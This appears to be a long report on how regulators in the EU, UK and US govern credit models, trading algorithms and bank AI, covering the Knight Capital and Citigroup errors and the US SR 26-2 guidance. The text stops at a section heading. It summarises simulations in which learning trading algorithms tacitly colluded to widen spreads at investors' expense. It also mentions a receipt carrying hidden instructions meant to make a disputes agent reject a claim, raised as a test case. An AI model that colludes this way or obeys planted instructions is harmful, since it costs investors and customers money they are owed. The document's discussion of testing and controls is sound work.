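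*Machine Learning and IRB Capital Requirements* (Hurlin and Pérignon, 2023) describes the wider disagreement over machine learning in capital models. Supporters expect it to measure credit risk better and help more people get credit, while others worry that opaque models could threaten financial stability. Banks' incentives add to that worry, because developers can train hundreds of versions of a flexible model that perform about equally well, and the bank benefits from choosing the one that requires the least capital.

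The banks' replies predate the ECB's guidance, so they do not show how far practice has changed since. The ECB says it added the section because the industry had asked for clarification, which suggests that uncertainty about approval was an obstacle. Clearer expectations reduce that uncertainty, but banks still have to explain, document and validate complex models. A bank will do that extra work only if the complex model is noticeably better than a simple one.

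Strict approval may also have pushed complex models into other parts of the bank. The European Commission allows a bank's internal estimates to differ from those it uses for capital, if the differences are reasonable and documented. The ECB warns of added risks when banks adapt a capital model for other purposes, for example by updating it more often or adding data from social media. A bank can therefore decide on loans using a model that is more complex, and changes more often, than the one the supervisor approved.

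## Testing and shutdown rules for trading algorithms

A faulty trading algorithm can lose hundreds of millions of dollars before anyone finds the fault, while a bank usually has time to correct an inaccurate capital model because the loans it covers run for months or years. Trading rules therefore combine tests before release with automatic limits on orders and a way to stop trading at once. They do not require a supervisor to approve an algorithm in advance.

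### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after installing software incorrectly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying them.

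Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. The router ran on eight servers, and Knight had written new code for it so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme. A technician copied the code to seven servers and missed the eighth. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

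Power Peg originally stopped sending child orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that tracked this to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. When 212 customer orders reached the eighth server in 2012, Power Peg kept sending child orders after those orders had been filled. It made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

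Knight's staff could have caught the problem earlier. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw the positions growing, but their monitoring tool did not display the limits and lagged when volumes were high. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

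The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers that trade directly on exchanges to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks. The SEC found breaches at almost every stage:

- Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.
- It had no firm-wide capital limit that automatically blocked further orders.
- It had no written procedure for a second technician to check an installation, or for retesting old code.
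- Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.
- Yearly reviews did not consider whether the router could malfunction, and the written description of the controls was incomplete.
- The chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when the rule requires certification that the controls actually comply.

The unenforced capital limit was probably the most expensive of these failures. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but no software enforced it. If the positions grew steadily to their combined $6.65 billion, they passed $2 million within the first second. An automatic stop at that point would have kept the damage from the technician's mistake small.

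Knight also had an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a disaster recovery test to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not consider whether others could also send bad orders.

The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight in its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and controls.

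The Knight case is still relevant to AI systems, even though Knight's router did not use machine learning, because a limit on orders works the same way whether the wrong orders come from old code, a typing error or a badly trained model.

### The EU rules, from the first test to the yearly review

In the EU, the main rule is Article 17 of MiFID II, the directive on markets in financial instruments. It requires firms that use trading algorithms to have resilient systems with enough capacity, suitable limits, and controls that prevent erroneous orders. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) sets out the details, and the United Kingdom kept it after leaving the EU.

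A firm must first test a new algorithm in an environment separate from its live trading environment. The tests must show that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it "continues to work effectively in stressed market conditions". The last of these is a robustness requirement. The firm must also check that the algorithm communicates correctly with each exchange, and a person designated by senior management must authorise its release.

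Any material change to the live systems also needs a prior review, and the firm must record who made the change and who approved it. These duties would have exposed some of Knight's weaknesses, but perhaps not the missed server, because a reviewer can approve a sound change that a technician then installs incorrectly.

Before an algorithm goes live, the firm must limit how many instruments it trades, how many exchanges it uses, the size of its positions, and the price, value and number of its orders. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British markets regulator, reviewed ten trading firms for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) and found that they released algorithms slowly and in phases. Some sent small pilot trades first to see whether the algorithm behaved as expected.

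Once the algorithm is running, every order must pass automatic checks before it leaves the firm. The European Commission requires price collars, which block orders outside a set price range, and limits on the value and volume of each order. Firms must also cap the number of messages they send to an exchange. Another control, the execution throttle, disables a strategy after it has run a set number of times, until a designated person switches it back on.

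In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, says these controls must include hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. It also strongly recommends soft blocks, which warn a trader at a lower threshold and let the trader proceed. Because a thousand small child orders can each pass a check and still add up to an enormous order, ESMA expects firms to compare the running total of child orders with the original order, which Knight's router did not do.

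The trader responsible for the algorithm and an independent risk function must both monitor trading in real time. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. At Knight's average pace, five seconds would have meant about 7,400 trades and $12 million of unwanted positions. Positions of that size are manageable if somebody responds immediately, but the law only requires a response "as soon as possible", and Knight's staff took 45 minutes to respond even though the positions were on their screens.

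In an emergency, a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange. The European Commission calls this "kill functionality". The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order, so that it can cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest.

A kill function cancels orders that are still waiting, but it cannot reverse trades that have already happened. If Knight had used one after 20 minutes, it would still have owned billions of dollars of unwanted shares. Cancelling orders also does not stop a faulty algorithm from sending new ones, so the firm needs a separate way to shut the algorithm down.

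Shutting an algorithm down can cause losses. Suppose an algorithm buys €50 million of shares and sells futures, contracts whose value follows the same shares, to protect the firm against a fall in price. If someone stops it after it has bought the shares but before it has sold the futures, a 4% fall costs the firm €2 million. The EU rules therefore require the firm to plan how it will manage open orders and positions after a shutdown. The firm must also be able to shut the algorithm down without creating disorderly trading, which is harder if many others are withdrawing at the same time.

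Finally, the firm must assess and validate all this every year. Its risk management function writes a validation report, internal audit checks it if the firm has one, and senior management approves it. The firm must then correct any deficiencies. It must also test its continuity plans and simulate cyber attacks each year. Most of the checking is internal, though supervisors can examine the results.

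The FCA read these assessments at the ten British firms and found them better than in its previous review, in 2018. All ten firms had adequate controls on orders. But some had skipped parts of the regulation, such as outsourcing, and some compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders. The FCA disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had obtained attestations from two firms, formally assuring it that they would act.

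### Twice the busiest traffic

The yearly assessment includes the only numerical stress test in these rules. The firm doubles the highest number of messages it sent and received in the previous six months and checks that its systems can cope. It does the same with its highest trading volume.

Suppose a firm's busiest day in the past six months brought 40 million messages and 300,000 trades. It would run one test with 80 million messages and another with 600,000 trades. ESMA accepts that the trade test is harder, because the firm has to simulate everything from generating an order to processing the finished trade, so a "reasonable level of assurance" is enough.

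The result depends heavily on the period over which the firm counts messages, which the regulation leaves open. If the firm spreads 80 million messages evenly over a trading day of eight and a half hours, its systems have to handle about 2,600 a second. But messages arrive in bursts. If the busiest second brought 20,000 messages, doubling that figure gives 40,000 a second, about 15 times the evenly spread rate. A firm that tested only the daily total could pass at a rate far below one it had already experienced.

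The six-month window also excludes earlier crises. Suppose a firm receives 90 million messages on one day during a crisis in March, and 30 million on its busiest day from April to September. A test in October would use 60 million messages, a third fewer than the firm received in March. The required test becomes easier the longer markets stay calm, even though calm markets do not make the next crisis any smaller. A sensible firm would therefore keep using the March figure in its tests.

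The test also covers the controls, including the kill function and the monitoring system. Testing the monitoring system is useful because Knight's monitoring tool lagged when staff needed it.

The test measures capacity, which is part of resilience, but not whether the algorithm makes good decisions. Suppose a learning algorithm quotes prices at which it will buy and sell a share, and the gap between the two prices was always between one and three cents in its training data. In a panic the gap widens to 40 cents, and the training data contains no similar case. The algorithm may treat the new prices as a bargain and keep buying as the price falls. The firm's systems could process all 80 million messages correctly while the algorithm made a bad choice each time.

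The general duty to test for stressed markets doesn't specify numbers or scenarios. The FCA found that some firms replayed past periods of stress, some invented theoretical scenarios and others used both. The best firms added each new market shock to their test data soon after it happened. Other firms considered too few scenarios, and firms that bought their algorithms relied on the vendor's tests.

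Even a good replay of past market data treats prices as fixed, so it cannot show what a learning algorithm would learn from the effects of its own selling. A simulation with artificial traders can show this, but its accuracy depends on how closely those traders imitate real ones.

### The Citigroup error of May 2022

The British and German penalties on two Citigroup companies show that existing controls can fail. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of shares on the morning of 2 May 2022, a British public holiday. The trader typed the amount into the units field instead of the value field, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

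| What happened to the order | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks in the order management system stopped part of it | $248 billion |
| The algorithmic trading system blocked seven further orders at once | $7 billion |
| The same system suspended 242 orders during trading | $163 billion |
| The algorithm sold shares on European exchanges | $1.4 billion |

The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest of the order at 09:10, about 15 minutes after entering it. By then a major European share index had fallen just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million.

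Automatic controls therefore stopped most of the order. The choice of algorithm also helped, because it split each sale into small pieces to spread over the day. An algorithm that sold as fast as possible could have done far more damage in the same 15 minutes.

Several other controls failed. A single pop-up window listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 lines without scrolling. The trader could override all the soft blocks without reading them, and did. The London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket of shares, although Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013.

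Citigroup had set its hard block on the value of each company's shares at $2 billion. The erroneous orders averaged about $1.3 billion per company, so a typical one passed. The trader had meant to sell an average of about $166,000 per company, so the limit was some 12,000 times the average intended order. Citigroup later reduced the limit to $250 million, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms.

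Human monitoring was almost no help. The team that normally watched these trades was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not react to 284 alerts. A second team's system had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team e-mailed about the incident 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order and followed up four hours later.

The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately and never following an order through all of them. Each system could work as designed while together they let an absurd order through. Nolte and colleagues see the same weakness in most research on machine-learning models.

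The fines were larger relative to the loss than Knight's. The FCA imposed £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024).

In Germany, BaFin's *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024) announced a fine of €12,975,000 on a separate Citigroup company for lacking effective limits and controls against erroneous orders. The company had outsourced its monitoring of algorithmic trading to the London firm, but BaFin still held it responsible. BaFin noted that the maximum fine for such a breach is €5 million or up to 10% of total revenue. Reuters (via Zawya) called the fine the largest by BaFin's consumer protection division and quoted Citigroup in Germany as saying it had taken steps to strengthen its controls.

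Both British authorities relied on broad duties to act with skill and manage risk, as well as on specific rules for trading systems. The trading algorithm itself was not faulty, since it sold what the trader's order specified, but the authorities did not have to show a fault.

It is less reassuring that regulators imposed the penalties only after the errors had caused damage. The PRA had criticised Citigroup's trading controls repeatedly since 2018. In May 2018, a Citigroup desk bought 2 million shares for a client without making the matching sale, partly because its monitoring system did not link related orders or rank alerts by size. That error cost $2.7 million. Citigroup corrected many of the problems that its auditors and supervisors found, but regulators did not fine it until a later error disrupted markets in 13 countries. The SEC also acted against Knight after the loss, although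 the breaches it found had begun more than a year earlier.

ESMA and national authorities reviewed firms' order controls across the EU in 2024 to follow up on the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. ESMA concluded that most firms had built the controls into their trading, but that their practices often differed and were "not always robust". It now expects firms to justify their limits with data, count how often each control is triggered, and test controls after any event that suggests they are not working.

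### Machine learning under rules that do not mention it

The EU trading rules apply to machine-learning algorithms even though neither MiFID II nor the 2017 regulation specifically addresses AI. The rules apply when a computer determines some feature of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. ESMA's examples include strategies driven by machine learning, even where the model only influences another algorithm that places the orders. A system is still covered if a person must approve each order.

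The testing rules have one real gap. They do not apply when a neural network recommends selling a share and a trader then decides and places the order by hand, because this is not algorithmic trading, even if the trader follows every recommendation. ESMA still expects firms that trade this way to have some controls against erroneous orders under their general duties.

Retraining is the hardest part of the rules to apply. Firms must test again after a material change, which ESMA defines as one that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance. Its examples include "retraining or modifying machine learning components", and it says it would be good practice to consider retesting after the changes it lists. This wording is softer than a strict reading of the rules, under which a firm that retrains its model every night would need to test and authorise it every night.

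ESMA also warns, much as the ECB does for capital models, that many small adjustments can add up to an untested material change. A firm could detect this by running a fixed set of market scenarios through the model each night and comparing its orders with those of the last authorised version. Comparing them with the previous night's orders would miss a slow drift.

Compliance staff must understand in general terms how the firm's algorithms work, and ESMA infers from this that the algorithms should be explainable. It expects supervisors to check whether the yearly self-assessment takes account of AI, and firms to consider AI-generated trading signals when they set their order limits. ESMA's guidance is not binding, and firms do not have to explain why they depart from it. National authorities can still use it in inspections, and the Central Bank of Ireland's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic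 Trading in the EU* (2026) passed it on to firms in April.

The AI Act adds little here because trading is not on its list of high-risk uses, though ESMA points out that the list is subject to yearly review. In Britain, the FCA told firms in its 2025 review that their testing must keep pace with technology, but it did not single out machine learning or create new requirements.

Order limits suit machine learning because they work without anyone having to understand the model. A price collar blocks an order priced too far from the market as reliably when it comes from a neural network as when it comes from a simple formula. Order limits are much less useful against an algorithm that does harm through orders that all look normal.

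Tacit collusion is the best-studied example. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a market in which several informed traders used reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards by trial and error. Without communicating or being told to co-operate, the programs learned to trade less aggressively against one another and earned more than they would have under competition.

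The simulated traders reached this result in two ways. In some markets, they learned to punish a rival that traded too aggressively, which made restraint more profitable. In others, they learned badly, abandoning aggressive strategies after a few unlucky losses even though those strategies would have been profitable in the long run. Because all the programs shared this bias, none took advantage of the others' caution.

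A firm could not discover either effect by testing its own algorithm against historical data, because the behaviour develops only when learning algorithms interact. The orders would also pass every limit, and none would look erroneous. Suppose that algorithms quoting prices for a share learned to keep the gap between buying and selling prices at four cents when competition would have reduced it to two. Investors would then pay an extra cent per share, or $100,000 a day on 10 million shares.

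The EU regulation requires automated surveillance for signs of market manipulation. But these systems look for suspicious patterns in trading by a firm and its clients, and a slightly wide price gap is not suspicious in itself. It would also be hard to say which firm had broken a rule, since none had agreed to anything.

This evidence comes from simulations in which a few simple algorithms trade with each other for a very long time under stable conditions. Real markets change faster, and a new competitor can undercut firms that keep their spreads too wide. The nearest real-world evidence is from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that profit margins rose after stations apparently adopted pricing algorithms. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted them.

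Little is publicly known about how learning algorithms trade under stress. The FCA described the stress tests that firms run but not how the algorithms performed in them, and firms have commercial reasons to keep those results private. The present rules let each firm design its own test. Supervisors could learn more by having several firms simulate the same stressed market and comparing what their algorithms do.

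## Model risk guidance for banks in the United States

From 2011 until April 2026, American banks had more detailed guidance on testing their models than trading firms in the EU, which design their own stress tests under a general duty. Supervisors then replaced that guidance with a shorter text that no longer recommends testing models with extreme inputs and does not cover generative AI or AI agents.

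### The 2011 guidance

*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and OCC, defined a model as a quantitative method that applies "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories" to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition included methods that relied on expert opinion, as long as the output was a number. It therefore covered the bank's loan model and probably its backup scorecard, even if experienced lenders had chosen the points. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve reference. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017.

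The guidance's main principle was "effective challenge", or critical analysis by people who understand a model, are objective about it and have enough influence to get it changed. For example, a validator reviewing a new loan model needs the skill to spot that it underestimates defaults among the self-employed, a salary that does not depend on loan volumes, and enough standing to delay the launch. If a model had significant deficiencies, the bank was supposed to stop using the model or tightly restrict its use until the bank had resolved them.

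The Federal Reserve and OCC also described specific tests. In a sensitivity analysis, the bank changes inputs slightly and checks that the output moves by a plausible amount. If a 1% rise in an applicant's debts moves the estimated probability of default from 2% to 2.1%, the change is plausible, but a jump to 9% suggests an unstable model. Changing several inputs together can reveal unexpected interactions. In a stress test of the model, the bank tries a wide range of values, including extreme ones, "to verify that the model is robust" and to find out where it stops working. The agencies expected banks to repeat these tests periodically after launch.

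The bank also needed early-warning measures for models that predict far ahead. A lender may wait three years to learn who defaults, but within two months it can count how many new borrowers missed their first payment.

Under the guidance, all banks "should ensure" that their policies were consistent with its "supervisory expectations". This wording helps explain why examiners came to treat the guidance almost as law. In a speech the Federal Reserve published in May 2026, Michelle Bowman conceded that supervisors had extended the guidance "beyond its original purpose".

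The rule of thumb that banks had to validate every model every year went further than the 2011 guidance, which called for a yearly *review* of each model that could simply confirm earlier validation work. In 2025 the OCC clarified that community banks did not need to validate their models annually. According to *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*, the OCC also promised that examiners would not criticise a bank solely for how often it validated its models, if its approach suited its risks.

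### What replaced it

The three agencies jointly issued the new guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, is 12 pages long, down from 21 for the old guidance. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC withdrew several related documents the same day, including its 1997 guidance for examining credit scoring models.

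The guidance now defines a model as a "complex quantitative method" that applies statistical, economic or financial theories. It excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind them. The loan model still qualifies, but a scorecard based on lenders' experience probably does not. If the credit bureau's feed failed for a month and the bank had to rely on the scorecard, it would probably be using a method that the guidance does not cover.

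The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it can also be relevant to smaller banks with many complex models or unusual activities. Upstart's planned national bank would be an obvious candidate, whatever its size, because AI underwriting is its main business.

How much checking a model needs depends largely on its materiality, which combines exposure (how much of the bank's business depends on the output) and purpose (what the bank uses the output for). A model used to decide on $2 billion of consumer loans is material on both counts. A model that forecasts branch visits is probably immaterial, so the bank may do little more than list it and watch for changes in how staff use it. Complexity and poor data add to a model's risk. The bank should also consider its models together, because if the loan model and the credit-card model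 use the same credit bureau feed, an error in it will affect both.

Validation still has the same main components as in 2011:

- Conceptual soundness: the bank examines the model's design, assumptions and data. If the model is too complex to judge from theory, it can compare the results with those of other models or use tools that show which inputs matter.
- Outcomes analysis: the bank compares predictions with what happened, for example through back-tests.
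- Ongoing monitoring: the bank checks whether changes in its products, customers or markets have made the model less accurate. If so, it can rebuild the model or add an overlay, such as raising every predicted default rate by one percentage point.

Monitoring is the component that best addresses distribution shift, though it detects the problem only once conditions have changed.

A bank normally validates a model before first using it, but it can use an unvalidated model for an urgent business need if it limits the model's use or monitors it closely. A bank that buys a model should also validate it or have an outside party do so. The bank may not have access to the vendor's code or training data, but it can still compare the model's predictions with its own customers' repayments.

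### Tests with extreme inputs

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to inputs | Sensitivity analysis, repeated periodically | Not mentioned |
| Extreme inputs | Stress tests to find where the model fails | Not mentioned |
| Unusual market conditions | Tests should include scenarios outside ordinary expectations | Monitoring should take account of changing conditions |
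| Data from another period | Back-tests on a period that developers did not use | Out-of-time tests, as one option |
| Frequency | A review at least once a year | Depends on the model |

The omission matters for gradient boosting, a common method for credit models. Gradient boosting adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors of those before it. A tree sorts applicants by cut-offs, such as whether unemployment is above 5.5%, and can only learn cut-offs within the range of its training data.

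Suppose unemployment stayed between 3.5% and 6% while the bank collected its data. The highest cut-off the model learned is then below 6%. If it predicts that 3% of borrowers will default when unemployment is 6%, it therefore also predicts 3% when unemployment is 10%, provided the other inputs stay the same.

A developer who entered an unemployment rate of 10% would notice this within minutes, but an out-of-time test would reveal it only if the later period included high unemployment. A bank that trained its model on loans from 2021 to 2023 and tested it on loans from 2024 would learn almost nothing about how the model would perform in a recession, even though the new guidance recommends this method.

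The error could be expensive. If 7% of borrowers defaulted instead of 3%, and the bank lost 45% of each defaulted loan, it would lose $63 million instead of $27 million on $2 billion of loans.

Banks can still run these tests, and many probably will, since they already have the staff and software. But a validator who wants time for a stress test can no longer cite a sentence in the agencies' guidance to support the request.

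### "Will not result in supervisory criticism"

The agencies promise that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism" and cite their own rules on the status of guidance in a footnote. Since 2021, those rules have barred examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance, so the promise affects examiners' habits more than it changes the law.

The same footnote contains the exception for violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner who finds that the bank never tested its loan model for a recession therefore has to explain why this is dangerous. Previously, the examiner only had to point to the missing test.

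That has also become harder. The OCC has revised its policy on "matters requiring attention", the formal findings that a bank must correct. According to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*, the revision aims to focus on issues that materially affect safety, soundness and compliance with the law. If the bank in the example has $4 billion of capital, it could argue that an extra loss of $36 million is not material because it is less than 1% of capital. The examiner would have a stronger case if the bank had also failed to test its mortgage and credit-card models. The OCC can be stricter with a large or complex bank than with a community bank.

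The FDIC's promise is narrower because it covers only non-compliance "alone". This leaves examiners slightly more room, since they could cite a missing test to support a finding based on other evidence.

### The exclusion of generative AI and agents

Another footnote states that generative and agentic AI models are "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore "not within the scope of this guidance". It adds that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any system the guidance does not cover. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, such as the gradient-boosted loan model.

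The agencies do not define either excluded category, and many systems combine excluded AI with models that the guidance covers. For example, a bank might use a document reader, which the guidance excludes, to extract incomes for a loan model, which it covers. The loan model's risk depends partly on the quality of its inputs, so anyone validating it properly has to ask how often the reader gets incomes wrong.

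In November 2026 the OCC published a framework for examiners that is closer to guidance on the excluded systems (OCC, 2026). It covers "super intelligence", the government's new term for AI under a recent executive order, and the OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems than to other models. Its 16 components include testing, human oversight and operational resilience.

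The framework bases risk on what a system can do. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. For more consequential systems, a bank may document and test how it would detect a failure, suspend the system and continue its business, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

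The OCC's framework usually uses the verb "may." Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Because the OCC alone issued it, it does not guide examiners at the Federal Reserve or the FDIC.

Examiners were asking about AI before the framework existed. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that routine examinations included detailed questions about governance, suppliers and kill switches. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) added that regulators wanted to know whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. Even if examiners only ask questions and make no criticism, a bank that has to admit it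 cannot switch an agent off will probably fix the problem before their next visit.

### A credit model and a disputes agent

Suppose a bank with $40 billion in assets uses two AI systems. One is the gradient-boosted loan model. The other is an agent that uses a supplier's language model to handle customers' complaints about payments they do not recognise. The agent reads each complaint, looks up the transaction, decides whether to refund the customer and writes a reply.

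| | Credit model | Disputes agent |
|---|---|---|
| The bank must | Avoid unsafe practices; not discriminate unlawfully; give rejected applicants specific reasons | Avoid unsafe practices; investigate disputes by the legal deadline; correct errors |
| The bank should | Validate the model, compare predicted and actual defaults, and monitor it | Choose suitable controls through its own risk management |
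| The bank may | Test extreme inputs; start before validation if the need is urgent and it adds safeguards | Borrow methods from model validation; use the OCC's framework as a checklist |

The duties in the first row come from law, so the guidance's exclusions don't affect them. For instance, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act generally gives a bank ten business days to investigate a disputed electronic payment, or 45 days if it provisionally refunds the customer. The deadline applies whether a person or an agent does the work. It keeps running if the bank switches the agent off, so the bank needs staff or another system to take over.

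The systems differ in the second row, where the credit model's validators have several pages of advice and the agent's have one sentence. The agent's validators still have to decide how much the agent can do by itself. If it handles 2,000 disputes a day and an employee takes three minutes to approve each decision, the approvals take 100 hours a day, so the bank needs about 14 people. If the agent may settle disputes of up to $100 without approval, and 30% are larger, the bank needs only about four.

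The employees would then miss small errors, so the bank should also check a random sample of the cases the agent settled alone, including rejected claims in particular. Customers who wrongly receive $80 will rarely complain, and many who are wrongly refused it will not complain either, even though the law may entitle them to the money.

Testing the agent with unusual inputs is at least as important as testing the credit model. A merchant could submit a receipt containing hidden instructions to reject the claim, or a customer could describe two payments in one message. The 2011 guidance's advice to look for the boundaries of a model's effectiveness applies well to such inputs, although it was not written with them in mind.

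### Relief from box-ticking, or a gap?

In October 2025 the CBA (2025), which represents consumer banks, had called for a "risk-based and innovation-centric approach" to models and suppliers. It also wanted the agencies to teach their staff more about AI, to dispel concerns it considered unfounded. Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, has similarly argued that examiners should use judgement instead of "arbitrary checklists", according to Traders Union's *OCC outlines bank regulatory overhaul and innovation push in U.S. banking*.

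Treating all models alike can take much more staff time than prioritizing the most material ones. Suppose a bank has 400 models and each full validation takes 200 hours. Validating them all every year takes 80,000 hours, or about 44 full-time employees. If the bank validates the 80 most material models every year and the others every four years, it needs about 18. The other 26 employees could examine the important models more thoroughly, although the bank is not required to keep them.

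There is also a reasonable argument for leaving out generative AI, because free text is harder to test than a prediction of whether a borrower will default. Detailed instructions written in April 2026 could have been out of date by the end of the year. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

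American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to resolve many concerns about AI agents on their own. It cites a finding that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. This is weak evidence about banks, because the figure covers every industry and starts before ChatGPT existed.

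Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has called on regulators to scrap the policies that make it harder for supervisors to criticize banks.

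The exclusion could also distort banks' choices. A bank choosing between gradient boosting and a language model to assess loan applications would find more guidance for gradient boosting, which is easier to test. A bank that disliked validation might prefer the language model for that reason, though it would still have to explain each rejection to the applicant.

The agencies have good reason to focus on material models, but that does not explain why they dropped the tests with extreme inputs. They could have recommended these tests for material models only, which would have cost banks little and covered the conditions in which a loan model is most likely to fail.

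### The promised consultation and other American rules

In April 2026 the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

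The Treasury has helped to produce voluntary tools. One is the AI Lexicon, a glossary from a public-private group that the Treasury formed. Independent Banker reports that the glossary should help executives and risk, compliance and IT managers understand one another, and that it is also intended for bank examiners. Shared definitions would be useful when a bank asks a supplier whether its model is "robust". A companion framework adapts NIST's general framework to financial firms.

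State supervisors may have more influence on smaller banks. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A bank below the $30 billion threshold could therefore face detailed questions from its state examiner about a model that the federal guidance generally leaves out. Bowman, however, has called for lighter oversight of smaller institutions (Randall, 2026, *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms*).

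stayblog's *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Roundup* lists several other measures that financial firms should follow. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, dealt with discrimination in decisions such as lending and did not require models to stay accurate in a recession. New York's RAISE Act applies to developers of the most advanced models, so it could affect the supplier of the disputes agent but not the bank. The SEC's Regulation S-P requires brokers and investment advisers to protect customers' information, including from leaks by an AI agent, while its market access rule covers orders that their algorithms send to exchanges.

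## Operational resilience and model risk rules in the United Kingdom

British regulators apply their existing rules to generative AI rather than writing separate ones. Unlike the American agencies, they have not excluded it from their model risk guidance. The operational resilience rules apply when a bank's AI interrupts an important service. At many banks, the model risk principles of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisory arm, also apply when the AI produces bad estimates.

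Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, reports that many respondents to a 2022 discussion paper on AI saw no regulatory barriers to using it safely (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). Many of the replies came from financial firms and their trade bodies, so they are better evidence that the rules do not obstruct firms than that the rules protect customers.

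The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) relies mainly on two general regimes. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime makes named executives personally accountable for their part of the firm. If a bank's loan model wrongly rejected thousands of applicants, the bank could have to explain why it had not noticed, and a named executive would be responsible for that explanation.

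### Important services and impact tolerances

The operational resilience rules are binding and have applied since March 2022. They cover banks, building societies, insurers, exchanges, payment companies and the larger investment firms. A firm first identifies its important business services, meaning services to outside users whose disruption could cause those users intolerable harm, endanger the firm or destabilise markets. Card payments would qualify at most retail banks, but staff payroll would not, because its users are inside the bank.

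For each of these services the firm sets an impact tolerance, which is the maximum disruption it considers tolerable. This always includes a length of time and can include other measures, such as the number of customers affected. The firm then maps the people, premises, technology, data and suppliers behind the service, and tests whether it could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. Its board approves a written self-assessment.

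Firms had until 31 March 2025 to make sure they could stay within their tolerances. A firm that cannot do so in a severe but plausible scenario is breaking the rules, even if no disruption has happened.

### A fraud filter blocks most card payments

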